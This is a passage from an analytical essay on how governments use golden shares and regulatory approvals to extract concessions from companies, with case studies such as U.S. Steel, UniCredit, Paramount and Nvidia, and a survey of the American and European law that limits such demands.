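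This exchange turned a power that the government could use once into one it can use repeatedly. After an ordinary approval, a buyer that breaks its promises faces whatever penalties the agreement contains. U.S. Steel must also get the government's consent whenever it wants to do something on the list.

The government intervened within three months. Granite City Works in Illinois no longer made its own steel, but about 800 people there processed slabs from other plants. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told them this work would stop in November. It planned to keep paying them and to maintain the site, apparently to honour its promise not to close the plant. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the chief executive, David Burritt, and told him the president would use the golden share to prevent the shutdown. On September 19 the company announced that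 it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City. In December it said it would restart one of the plant's idle blast furnaces, citing customer demand.

Granite City is a weaker example of leverage than it first appears. The government used its share for its original purpose, threatening to block a decision that the share arguably covered. It did not trade consent to one decision for conduct on another. However, the phone call spared the government from having to prove that the share covered a plant that had stopped work but still paid its staff. The company gave way without challenging the share's wording, perhaps because it expected to need the government's consent, or the government's tariffs on foreign steel, many times again.

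The original deal was the clearer exchange, because the government gained lasting influence over plants, jobs and a company's name by consenting to a merger. In 2025 the shipbuilder Austal gave the Australian government similar rights: a veto over its defence subsidiary and an option to buy the subsidiary if Austal changed hands. ECGI describes the arrangement as protecting Austal against takeover.

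### Royal Mail and Chinese internet firms

The Czech investor Daniel Křetínský's EP Group needed the British government's approval under the National Security and Investment Act to buy Royal Mail's parent company. The final order under the act required only that Royal Mail keep providing services that support national security. According to Freshfields, the business department had separately negotiated a golden share with EP Group before the approval. The share lets the government veto moving the headquarters or tax residence abroad.

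The government's stated purpose was to protect the finances, customers, employees and brand of what it called an "iconic and important national institution". A veto on relocation serves only part of that purpose, because it keeps a taxpayer in the country but does not make letters arrive on time. It also gives the government little leverage, since the company may not want to move for decades. When an American investor bought half of Opella, which makes the painkiller Doliprane, France asked for terms more closely tied to what it feared losing. Its state investment bank took a 1.8 percent stake with a board seat, and the arrangement guarantees that production of certain medicines stays in France.

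Chinese "special management shares" give the state a more regular role. A state-backed fund typically buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary that runs an internet company's content business, and receives a board seat and a say over content. The Communist Party endorsed them for state media companies in 2013, and officials later extended them to private platforms. In April 2021 a state-backed company took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ECGI says the state acquired such shares in Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, and that these may be only the visible part of a wider network.

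TikTok, ByteDance's international business, has said the stake was needed to obtain a news licence for the group's Chinese apps. If so, the companies gave the state a share in return for regulatory approval, as Nippon Steel did. The official rationale is that whoever spreads news to hundreds of millions of people should answer to the state for what they publish, so control over content is a related concession by the state's own standards. The added effect of the shares is nearly impossible to measure because Chinese regulators can already remove an app from the stores or stop a stock market listing. A platform that obeys the state's director may just be obeying the regulator.

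### UniCredit and Banco BPM

Italy's "golden power" lets the government block takeovers in strategic sectors, including banking, or attach conditions to them. Despite its name, the power comes from statute, not from a share. On November 25, 2024, UniCredit, one of Italy's two largest banks, announced a €10.1 billion offer for Banco BPM, the third-largest. BPM considered the bid hostile and too low. According to Fortune (2025), Giorgia Meloni's government also opposed it because it hoped to create a third large banking group by combining BPM with Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which the state had bailed out.

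In a decree of April 18, 2025, the Italian government allowed UniCredit to take over BPM on several conditions. UniCredit had to end its business in Russia by early 2026, except for payments on behalf of Western companies. For five years it could not let BPM's lending fall relative to its deposits. It also had to maintain both banks' project finance in Italy and keep the investments that BPM's fund manager, Anima, held in Italian securities.

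The government said the Russian condition would stop the savings of BPM's customers from benefiting Russia's economy during the war in Ukraine, according to Euronext. In its decree, it also argued that UniCredit had too little control over its Russian subsidiary, which could not share customer information with its parent and which UniCredit's executives had been unable to visit since early 2022, as Giuseppe Fonte reported. The European Central Bank had separately demanded that UniCredit leave Russia. The government justified its demand on lending by saying in the decree that bank supervisors' powers seemed unsuited to preventing a fall in credit after the merger.

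UniCredit answered that the terms were "extremely burdensome" and amounted to government surveillance of its business strategy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. It had owned its Russian bank long before it bid for BPM. The demand that it leave Russia was a case of linkage, because the takeover let the government seek an exit that it had no other obvious way to force. Whether the demand was unrelated to the takeover depends on how seriously one takes the risk that Italian savings would reach Russia through a subsidiary that UniCredit could barely supervise.

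In July 2025, a regional administrative court in Rome ruled on UniCredit's appeal, upholding the order to leave Russia but striking down the conditions on the lending ratio and project finance. Reports differ on the Anima condition. An earlier article in Fortune (2025) says the court upheld it, while RTÉ reports that UniCredit said it was no longer binding after a clarification from the Treasury. The court also accepted that national security includes economic security, as the law firm CBA's *Golden Power* (2025) explains, so it did not object to economic aims in themselves. UniCredit called the ruling proof that the government had used its power illegitimately. A Treasury official said the government was satisfied because the court had kept the most important condition.

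UniCredit withdrew its offer later that month and blamed the government. The conditions applied only if the takeover went ahead, so the government obtained none of them. It did stop UniCredit from acquiring BPM, which may have been its aim. If the government cared enough about its third banking group, no concession could have satisfied both sides, and the conditions were in effect an unannounced refusal. But they could also have been a high opening demand from a government willing to let the deal through. The decree does not show which explanation is correct.

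UniCredit could leave because it was already building a stake in Germany's Commerzbank. The ECB cleared it to take control of that bank in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Unicredit cleared by ECB to take control of Commerzbank* (2026). The Italian government fared worse. BPM abandoned merger talks with Monte dei Paschi in 2026, which cleared the way for a €30.6 billion takeover by Intesa Sanpaolo, as Law360's *Banco BPM Drops Merger Talks With Monte Paschi* reported.

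UniCredit appealed a second time to have a court declare that it was no threat to national security, then dropped the appeal. Italy's highest administrative court closed the case in May 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*, the state's lawyers had described the decree as specific to this deal, so it should not serve as a precedent for later mergers. That helps UniCredit if it bids again in Italy, but it also means the next bidder cannot learn much from the decree about what the government will ask for.

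### Skydance and Paramount

In July 2024 Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison, agreed to merge with Paramount, the owner of the television network CBS, in a deal worth about $8 billion. Because CBS owns local stations, the merger needed the approval of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which decides whether a transfer of broadcast licences serves the public interest. The FCC had no share in Paramount, and its leverage would end when it approved the deal.

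The FCC's review of Skydance's merger with Paramount, the owner of CBS, took about ten months. During that time Donald Trump was suing CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Brendan Carr, whom Trump had made chairman of the FCC, revived a complaint about the same interview and said that companies with diversity policies should not expect approval of their mergers. At the start of July 2025 Paramount settled Trump's lawsuit for $16 million, most of it for his future presidential library. On July 22 Skydance promised the FCC in writing that the merged company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, that its news and entertainment would reflect a range of viewpoints, and that an ombudsman would examine complaints of bias at CBS for at least two years. The FCC approved the merger two days later by two votes to one.

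Carr justified the decision by saying that Americans no longer trusted the national news media to report fairly, and he welcomed Skydance's promise to change CBS. He denied that the president's lawsuit had played any part in the review. Anna Gomez, who voted no, said that the FCC was imposing unconstitutional controls on editorial judgment.

The three concessions differ in how well they fit the FCC's purpose. The FCC has long considered a range of viewpoints on the air part of the public interest, although it is odd for a government to obtain a promise about the content of news. A company's employment policies have less to do with who should hold a broadcast licence, and the $16 million payment has nothing to do with it. The payment settled a private lawsuit that many lawyers thought Paramount would win, and the money did not go to the FCC. No public document ties the settlement to the approval,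 so the case for a link rests on the timing and on there being few other explanations for the payment.

Paramount was in a poor position to wait because its controlling shareholder was short of money and its traditional television business was shrinking. Skydance may also have given up less than it seemed to, since an owner who already wanted to change CBS would lose little by promising to do so. After the deal closed in August, the company appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute, as ombudsman. In October it bought The Free Press, a news site critical of the mainstream media, and made its founder, Bari Weiss, editor-in-chief of CBS News. The commitments did not require that purchase.

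### Nvidia and AMD

Most of these governments asked firms to act in certain ways, but the United States asked two chipmakers for money. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for China to comply with earlier export limits. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders that it could not easily use elsewhere. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in China in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

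Export licences exist to protect national security, and Nvidia's payment did not serve that purpose. If the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, taking 15 percent of the price does not change that, and if they would not, the government had no security reason to refuse a licence. Trump argued that the H20 was obsolete and that the United States deserved something for letting Nvidia sell it. Lutnick had made a better argument for the sales, that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that is a reason to grant the licences for free. Among the known cases, this payment is the clearest example of a concession unrelated to the purpose of the licence. Freshfields calls such demands a break from the norm.

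The government had trouble collecting. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Chinese authorities were also discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, this time in return for 25 percent.

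| Case | Power | What needed consent | What the government obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal Telecom, 2010 | Special share | Sale of its stake in Vivo | A new investment in Brazil and a higher price for PT |
| U.S. Steel, June 2025 | Regulatory approval | Takeover by Nippon Steel | A permanent special share |
| U.S. Steel, September 2025 | Special share | Halting work at Granite City, arguably | Continued production |
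| Royal Mail, 2025 | Regulatory approval, with a share negotiated separately | Takeover by EP Group | A veto on moving abroad |
| ByteDance, 2021 | Regulatory approval | News licence | A 1 percent stake and a director |
| UniCredit, 2025 | Regulatory approval | Takeover of Banco BPM | None of its conditions, but the bidder left |
| Paramount, 2025 | Regulatory approval | Transfer of broadcast licences | Promises on news and diversity policy |
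| Nvidia and AMD, 2025 | Regulatory approval | Chip exports to China | A promised 15 percent of revenue |

### The cases that leave no record

These cases show that governments can obtain a great deal for their consent, but not how often they do. Suppose 100 companies seek a ministry's approval over ten years. The ministry approves 70 of their plans without asking for anything, and another 15 after the companies privately agree to a concession. Twelve companies drop their plans after an official hints that approval is unlikely, and the last three fight the ministry in public. A newspaper reader who sees those three fights will think the ministry is always quarrelling with companies. A researcher who counts formal refusals will find three at most and conclude that the power hardly matters. Neither will learn about the 15 private concessions or the 12 abandoned plans.

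Well-informed bargainers tend to settle at once, so the disputes that become public are disproportionately those in which someone misjudged the other side, as Telefónica and the Portuguese government seem to have done. When they settle early, both sides usually want to keep the terms private, because the company will need the government again and the government would rather not explain what it asked for.

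PT's case became public because the company had to hold a shareholder vote, and UniCredit's because the bank went to court. Granite City became known as a use of the golden share because somebody told a newspaper about a telephone call. Without that report, U.S. Steel's announcement would have looked like an ordinary change of plan. Freshfields describes the U.S. Steel share as the first *publicly disclosed* one that CFIUS has required. In Europe, national authorities notified the EU's screening system of 477 foreign investments in 2024, according to ECGI, and few of those would be familiar outside their industries.

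Because some cases go unreported, the famous disputes may overstate what governments usually obtain, if most consents come without conditions, or show only a small part of the total, if private concessions are common. These disputes also over-represent famous companies and politicians who like publicity, both of which probably make unrelated demands more likely.

Comparing the value of many companies with and without state powers avoids relying on known disputes. If governments regularly use those powers to extract concessions, investors should pay less for the shares. Bortolotti and Faccio (2006) tested this in *Reluctant privatization*, an earlier version of their work on who controls privatised firms. They matched each of 141 companies privatised in OECD countries before 1997 with a listed private company, in most cases from the same country and industry and of similar size. They compared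 each pair's market-to-book ratios, the stock market value of a company's equity divided by its value in the accounts, from 1996 to 2000.

Bortolotti and Faccio found prospectuses for 104 of the companies in this sample, and 62.5 percent of those companies had some form of golden share at the end of 1996. The definition is broad and includes caps on shareholdings as well as vetoes and rights to appoint directors. Golden shares were more common where the state was not the largest shareholder (66 percent of companies) than where it was (56 percent).

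The privatised companies were worth less than their private counterparts, but the average gap in the ratio shrank from 1.38 in 1997 to 0.61 in 2000. Government control did not explain the gap. Companies in which the state held special powers were not valued at a significant discount, and those in which it held more of the voting rights were, if anything, valued more highly. Bortolotti and Faccio had expected the opposite, on the theory that politicians use companies to win votes. Their explanation is that governments also rescue the companies they control. About 14 percent of the companies still under government control received a bailout in those years, compared with 6.5 percent of the more fully privatised ones.

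Investors did not seem to fear a state veto much, which is evidence that it is not always a heavy burden. But a company could have an ordinary share price even if it had made a real concession, such as keeping an unprofitable plant open for a minister who later rescued the company. The study also recorded only whether a government had special powers, not whether it used them. Most of those powers probably went unused during the five years, as Portugal's veto over PT did until Telefónica made an offer that the shareholders wanted to accept.

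## How the law limits what can be asked for consent

Suppose the battery maker's directors refuse to keep the old plant open, and ask a court to stop the minister from making that a condition of consent to the share issue. They would have to prove different things depending on where they sue and what kind of claim they bring. A judge in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would ask whether the minister, as a shareholder, owes the company any duties. American judges who review building permits ask whether a demand fits the harm the project would do. In a free-speech case, they ask whether the government is using its power to control what people say. The European Court of Justice asks whether the government should have such a veto at all.

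### Duties of a shareholder with a veto

Delaware's Court of Chancery made Georgetown pay damages for its treatment of Basho because the fund had controlled Basho's decision to accept its terms. The fund's consent right alone would not have proved control. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the test for control in a law usually known as SB 21.

Under the old test, judges decided after the fact whether a minority shareholder had actually controlled the company or the transaction, and their rulings were hard to predict. Mirvis (2025), in *SB 21’s § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, notes that judges found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla, for some purposes, with 21.9 percent of the votes, but did not find that Larry Ellison controlled Oracle with 28.8 percent. Tesla moved to Texas, and Delaware's lawmakers feared that other companies would follow.

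Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), a shareholder is a "controlling stockholder" if it holds a majority of the votes for directors or has a right to choose a majority of the board. A shareholder with neither qualifies only if it holds at least one third of the votes, has authority over the management of the business, and has as much power as a majority owner.

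A state whose special share carries a veto but no votes meets none of these conditions, however many decisions the veto covers. The definition is based on votes and board seats, whereas a veto's leverage depends on what the company can do if the holder refuses consent. A holder that could bankrupt a company by refusing consent may therefore have no legal duty to it.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the definition replaces the old test. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that it only determines who can use the Act's new protections, because it begins with the words "For purposes of this section", so judges can still apply the old test to shareholders with less than a third of the votes. Mirvis replies that a separate clause, without those words, rules out treating anyone who does not meet the definition as a controlling stockholder. According to the bill's official synopsis, too, shareholders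 who are not controlling stockholders "do not owe fiduciary duties". And Kahan and Rock's reading would treat a shareholder with 20 percent of the votes more harshly than one with 35 percent, which nobody seems to have intended.

Mirvis has the better argument, and practising lawyers seem to agree. For *Influence Without Control*, Bishop, Grace and Nili (2026) interviewed ten leading corporate lawyers, some who sue companies and some who defend them. All ten read the definition as covering the whole of Delaware company law.

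Judges have had little chance to decide the question. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, rejecting arguments that the Act unlawfully took powers from the Court of Chancery and cancelled claims that shareholders already had (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). *Ayers v. Foley*, decided in June, interpreted the new text but concerned the independence of directors (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026, *New Day, New Rules*). The old test still governs lawsuits that were pending on February 17, 2025. In one of them, the court applied it and dismissed a claim that an investment fund had controlled a company's financing (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

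In late October 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery let a shareholder claim proceed over the $8.9 billion buyout of R1 RCM, which manages hospitals' billing. The investment firm TowerBrook and the hospital group Ascension had taken part in the buyout. The court found that their joint investment vehicle was a controlling stockholder although it owned less than a third of the voting shares, according to Law360's *Delaware Chancery Keeps $8.9B R1 RCM Buyout Claim Alive*. The pension funds that sued had put the firms' stake at 35.6 percent. They also complained of veto rights, influence over the board and threats based on Ascension's position as R1's largest customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *TowerBrook, Ascension Sued by Funds Over $9 Billion R1 RCM Deal* (2025). Those investors had much more than a veto, so the case offers little help to a company whose only problem is that it needs an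 investor's consent.

Delaware has made vetoes easier to grant. In 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down an agreement under which the investment bank Moelis needed its founder's consent for mergers and other decisions. The legislature then changed the law that year to let companies give shareholders such powers by contract. Bishop and colleagues point out that an investor can now acquire practical control this way without a controller's duties, as long as it holds less than a third of the votes and cannot choose most of the board.

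Even a controller can protect most deals from challenge by getting the approval of either a committee with at least two disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. To buy out the other shareholders entirely, it needs both. The committee must have the power to reject the deal, but its members may still sensibly accept a holder's terms when the company would lose more without the holder's consent. Protection under the Act depends on who approved the terms, and hardly at all on why the company had to accept them.

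The Act also preserves claims against anyone who knowingly helps directors breach their own duties, and Mirvis thinks these are enough to deal with a bad shareholder who has less than a third of the votes. But these claims are poorly suited to hold-up. Directors who keep a loss-making plant open to save a more valuable factory are serving the company, so they commit no breach that the minister could have helped with.

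A government that holds a veto has further defences. When the insurer AIG was about to collapse in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion, and the government took almost 80 percent of the company in return. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued the bank for breaching a controller's duties under Delaware law. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2014, in *Starr International v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, because state company law could not govern how the bank carried out a federal rescue. A government with a veto over a company it considers vital to national security would probably make the same argument.

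The federal government is also immune from lawsuits unless Congress has agreed to them. Congress allows claims for money under contracts, claims for property the government has taken, and requests for court orders against agencies that break the law. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency for this purpose. This matters to U.S. Steel because the president personally holds the powers of its special share while in office. The company could still seek an order against the officials who carry out the president's decisions.

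### Building permits

The law comes closest to separating related from unrelated concessions in four US Supreme Court cases about building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beachfront bungalow with a three-bedroom house. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their part of the beach, arguing that the bigger house would block the ocean view from the road.

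The Court assumed that the commission could have protected the view by refusing the permit or by asking for a public viewing spot on the property. But a path along the sand did nothing for people on the road who could no longer see the water. The Court required an "essential nexus", meaning that a demand must serve the same purpose as the power to refuse. Justice Antonin Scalia compared the commission to a state that bans shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre but exempts anyone who pays $100 to the treasury. The ban is meant to protect the audience, which the payment does not do. He added that officials who can trade restrictions away have a reason to impose stricter ones than they want.

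*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much can be asked. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing and electrical supply store in Oregon and pave its car park. In return, the city asked for about a tenth of her land, for flood control along a creek and for a path for cyclists and pedestrians. Both demands were related to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger store attracts more traffic. But the city had not shown why the floodplain had to become public property, and it had claimed only that the path "could" take some cars off the road. The Court required the city to show "rough proportionality" between its demands and the harm from the project.

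In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner wanted to build on 3.7 acres of mostly wet land and offered to preserve another 11. The district wanted him either to build on only one acre or to pay for work on public wetlands several miles away. He refused both, and the district denied the permit. The Court held that the two tests apply to demands for money as well as land, and that they apply even when the agency denies the permit because the owner refused its demands. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for putting a manufactured home on a rural plot. The county had set the fee by legislation instead of negotiating it with the owner, and the Court unanimously held that the tests can apply to such fees too. It left open how closely a standard fee must match the effects of each project.

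In *Koontz*, Justice Samuel Alito explained why permit applicants need this protection. An owner will usually give up a strip of land worth less than the permit, even if the demand is unreasonable. The danger is that the government will collect the β(V − B) term in the price formula, which depends on how badly the applicant needs consent. The two tests try to remove that term and leave the government with only compensation for harm.

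In the earlier example of a project that did the holder $2 billion of harm, equal bargaining set the price of consent at $3.5 billion. A strict proportionality test would cap it at $2 billion. Refusing would cost the holder $1 billion, so it would still do better by consenting, and the cap need not stop the project. If the project did no harm, the test would not let the holder ask for anything.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Koontz*, feared that the tests would stop officials from suggesting ways to make a project acceptable, because each suggestion could lead to a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would tell them just to refuse. Her concern is serious where officials have good grounds for refusal, since the applicant then loses the chance to offer something better. It is weaker where an official has no objection to the project and only wants a payment.

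These tests would help the battery maker, because the share issue does not cause the old plant to close, but American courts have largely confined them to disputes over land. The tests come from the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so they cover only demands that would amount to a taking if the government imposed them directly. A demand to keep a plant open, hire workers or change a product restricts what a company does, and courts seldom treat such restrictions as takings. Cash is easier to classify as property, but in *Koontz* the payment was tied to a particular piece of land.

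The Court has also treated building on one's own land as a right, but some business licences as benefits to which the government can attach terms. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker could sell its products only if it gave regulators trade secrets that they could later disclose. The Court found no taking where the company had known the terms when it applied and the terms were rationally related to a legitimate purpose. This test is much easier for the government to meet than the one in *Nollan*. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limited this approach by holding that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand part of the crop.

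When a company's own articles contain the veto, the government could also argue that the company accepted it with the special share, perhaps in return for something valuable, and had no right to merge or issue shares without consent. The company could answer that it agreed to a veto for a particular purpose, not to every demand the holder might attach to it. The *Nollan* line of cases supports that answer in principle but does not require a court to accept it. These constitutional limits do not bind private investors, because the Constitution restricts only governments.

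### Demands for political compliance

The law limits a government more when it demands political support in return for its consent than when it demands money or jobs. The American unconstitutional-conditions doctrine bars a government from making people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, even one it could have refused for other reasons. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas public college had declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that he could challenge the decision as a punishment for his speech, even though he had no tenure and perhaps no right to the job.

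The government can still choose which activities to fund, but it cannot "leverage" that funding to control what recipients say outside the programme. The Supreme Court held this in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), which concerned American groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress had required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court's distinction is close to the one between related and unrelated concessions, and it can be just as hard to apply, because a government can define a programme so broadly that the speech falls within it.

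The government can also pressure a speaker through a third party. In October 2017 Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, began investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) endorsed for its members, some of which were unlawful. The NRA says that after the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the risk to their reputations from dealing with the NRA.

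In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's free-speech claim to go ahead. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce a company into cutting off the group in order to punish or suppress its views. Judges should consider the whole context, including the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the message, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the alleged offer to Lloyd's could be a threat or an inducement, and that either can be coercive.

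That last point matters most for veto rights, because a holder who trades consent for a favour can always call the exchange generous. Under *Vullo*, a minister who would approve a merger only if the company dropped a critic as a customer could not defend that condition by calling the approval a reward. A demand that the company itself support the government would face a similar objection under *Perry*.

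The protection covers only speech and other constitutional rights, so it would not stop a government from demanding a factory, a discount or a share of revenue. Political motives are also hard to prove when an official has a plausible economic or security reason for the same demand. And a company that wins may get no money. In July 2025, after the NRA's case returned to the federal appeals court in New York, the judges held that Vullo was immune from damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that this kind of pressure was unlawful. A court can still order an official to end the pressure despite such immunity, but by then a company may already have given in.

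### Golden shares in European law

The European Court of Justice usually examines whether a state's veto is itself compatible with the free movement of capital between countries, rather than whether a particular demand is. The veto attached to a special share can deter investors even if the government never uses it, because they cannot be sure of gaining influence in proportion to their investment. The veto must therefore serve a recognised public interest and go no further than necessary. Investors must be able to learn in advance when the government may use it, and to challenge a decision in court.

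The Belgian government passed this test in 2002. It held special shares in Distrigaz, a gas company, and in a pipeline company. Each company had to notify the minister before selling or pledging its strategic network, or changing its use. The minister could object only if the transaction threatened the country's energy supply. Any objection had to come within a strict time limit and give reasons that a court could review. The companies did not need permission, so they could go ahead if the minister did not object in time. The minister could also annul management decisions that conflicted with national energy policy.

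On the same day, the Court struck down France's special share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine, although France also wanted to protect its energy supply. Investors needed the minister's approval before their holdings passed one tenth, one fifth or one third of the company. The rules did not state the grounds for refusal, so a buyer could not predict the minister's decision or easily show that it was wrong. In a third judgment that day, against Portugal, the Court held that a government's general economic and financial aims cannot justify such restrictions.

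| | Belgium (upheld) | France (struck down) |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Energy supply | Energy supply |
| What the power covered | Strategic assets and some management decisions | Large shareholdings and control of key subsidiaries |
| How an investor or company proceeded | Went ahead unless the minister objected in time | Needed approval before buying a large stake |
| Grounds for refusal | A threat to national energy policy | Not stated |

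Britain argued that its special share in the airports operator BAA was a matter of ordinary company law because the veto was in the company's articles. The Court disagreed because the government had used its public powers to put the veto there. Italy later published criteria for using its special powers, but the Court found them too vague and too loosely connected to those powers. According to ECGI, the Court delivered 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013 and upheld only two arrangements.

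A minister who demanded an unrelated concession from the battery maker would struggle to defend it under this case law. Protecting jobs at an old plant is an economic aim, and a veto with no stated grounds resembles the French one. But the Court would be judging the veto power rather than the demand, and the company would still have to deal with the demand in the meantime. Portugal's government blocked the sale of Vivo eight days before the Court ruled against the state's special rights, and it still had enough leverage to influence the final deal.

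Governments also did not always give up much when they lost in court. According to ECGI's summary, *National Responses to the European Court of Justice Case Law on Golden Shares* (2017), by the political scientist Benjamin Werner, found that most states formally abolished their golden shares, and did so more readily when they had other ways to protect the same interests. France gave up its share in Elf but could still screen foreign investment in energy. Britain could rely on regulators in water and electricity, although it had already redeemed many of its shares there in 1995, before the first ruling. Germany and Italy had no comparable substitutes and resisted for years.

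The most persistent dispute concerned Volkswagen. German law capped any shareholder's votes at 20 percent and let the state of Lower Saxony, which owned about a fifth of the company, block major decisions. After losing in 2007, Germany removed the cap and the government's right to appoint directors, but kept the rule that 20 percent of votes is enough to block major decisions. The European Commission sued again, and in 2013 the Court dismissed the case, holding that Germany had done what the first judgment required.

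Werner's finding suggests that the rulings moved some of the states' leverage from company articles to regulation. That can still be an improvement, since a regulator usually has to give reasons and meet deadlines. But states can also use a power to screen investments to make broad demands, as UniCredit found in Italy. By the end of 2024, 24 of the EU's 27 members had screening laws. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a revision that would require all members to have one but leave the final decision to each state.

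### National security

Governments often have good reasons to want less scrutiny when they use a veto for national security. Their evidence may be secret, and judges have little experience in assessing what a foreign army could do with a factory or a chip. Wrongly overturning a veto may also do permanent damage, while wrongly upholding one costs the merging parties money. Detailed criteria can help a hostile buyer design a deal that avoids them. A government that cannot attach conditions may block deals it would otherwise have allowed.

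U.S. courts cannot review the president's decision that a foreign takeover threatens national security. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but did not question the president's judgment of the danger. The two sides settled the following year.

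European judges defer less. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), the Hungarian government had cited security of supply to stop a foreign-owned company from buying a small producer of gravel, sand and clay. The European Court of Justice held that concern about local supplies of building materials did not meet its standard, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

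Courts have much stronger reason to defer to the government's assessment of a danger than to its choice of a concession. For example, a court would need no secret evidence to see that a share of Nvidia's revenue did nothing to protect national security. A demand to keep a steelworks running is harder to judge, because a country might need the steel in a war. In that case, a judge could reasonably ask the government to explain how the demand protects national security and then accept any plausible answer. This approach would catch only the clearest abuses, but those are also the cases where secrecy and expertise give courts the least reason to defer.

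### Why companies settle

All of these limits depend on someone going to court, and a company that needs consent soon usually has good reason not to. Suppose each week of delay costs a firm $10 million, and the minister wants a concession that would cost it $200 million. If a lawsuit takes a year, the delay costs $520 million, so the firm saves money by conceding even if it is certain to win in court. Suing would make financial sense only if the concession cost more than $520 million, or more than $1.04 billion if the firm had only an even chance of winning. Winning may not bring consent either, because a court that strikes down an unlawful demand often sends the application back to the same official.

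*Koontz* shows how long a case can last. Coy Koontz applied for his permits in 1994 and died in 2000, and his son won in the Supreme Court in 2013. In *Vullo*, the companies under pressure, Lloyd's and two other insurance businesses, settled with the regulator and paid more than $13 million in fines instead of suing. The NRA sued because it had lost its insurers and had no settlement of its own to protect.

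Even lawyers make this calculation. In 2025 President Trump issued orders against several law firms whose work or staff he objected to, threatening their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued on free-speech and other grounds and won in the trial courts that year. Nine others made agreements with the president and promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work. Those nine knew the law well, but many of their clients regularly needed something from the government.

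Outsiders can rarely sue in the company's place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts had been removed by social media platforms accused federal officials of pressuring the platforms. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removals. Proving that pressure caused a decision is even harder when a company has conceded quietly, because the company has good reason to describe the concession as its own choice.

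Shareholders face a different obstacle because the right to sue over a demand may belong to the company. In 2011 Starr also sued the United States for unlawfully taking a stake in AIG, and AIG's directors later decided not to join the case. In 2015 a judge agreed that the government had no legal authority to demand the shares, but awarded nothing because the shareholders were no worse off than if the government had refused the loan. AIG would then have gone bankrupt, and they would probably have lost everything. In 2017 an appeals court threw out even the finding of illegality, because only AIG could decide to bring the claim.

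European law partly avoids this problem, because the European Commission can sue a government without waiting for a company to complain. The case still takes years, and it removes the veto for future deals without undoing concessions already made in return for consent. A company in a hurry would gain more from the Belgian arrangement's deadline. If ministers who say nothing by then lose the right to object, they can no longer hold out for more concessions without risking their veto.

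## How firms and drafters reduce the leverage

A court can only strike down a demand that someone has made. A firm that expects a demand may change its plans before anyone makes it, so there is no demand to challenge in court.

### The cost before any demand

Suppose a factory would cost a firm $6 billion to build and earn it $10 billion. The firm needs a minister's consent to open the factory and can apply only once the factory is ready. Without consent, the factory is worthless. If the firm could decide alone, it would build and gain $4 billion.

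Once the firm has spent the $6 billion, that money no longer affects the bargaining. The firm and the minister divide the $10 billion that consent would release, and if they bargain equally well, each gets $5 billion. That is less than the firm spent, so the directors, who foresee this, never build.

The minister also loses, since there is now no factory to consent to. If the two had agreed on terms before the firm spent anything, each would have received $2 billion of the $4 billion gain. In general, a firm that must spend first will build only if its share of the return, 1 − β, exceeds the outlay. The factory must therefore earn more than twice what it costs when β is 50 percent, and more than four times when β is 75 percent.

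Yang (2021), in *A Survey of the Hold-Up Problem in the Experimental Economics Literature*, reports that most studies find hold-up, but less of it than a theory of pure self-interest predicts. People in these experiments are somewhat less pessimistic than the directors, or less greedy than the minister.

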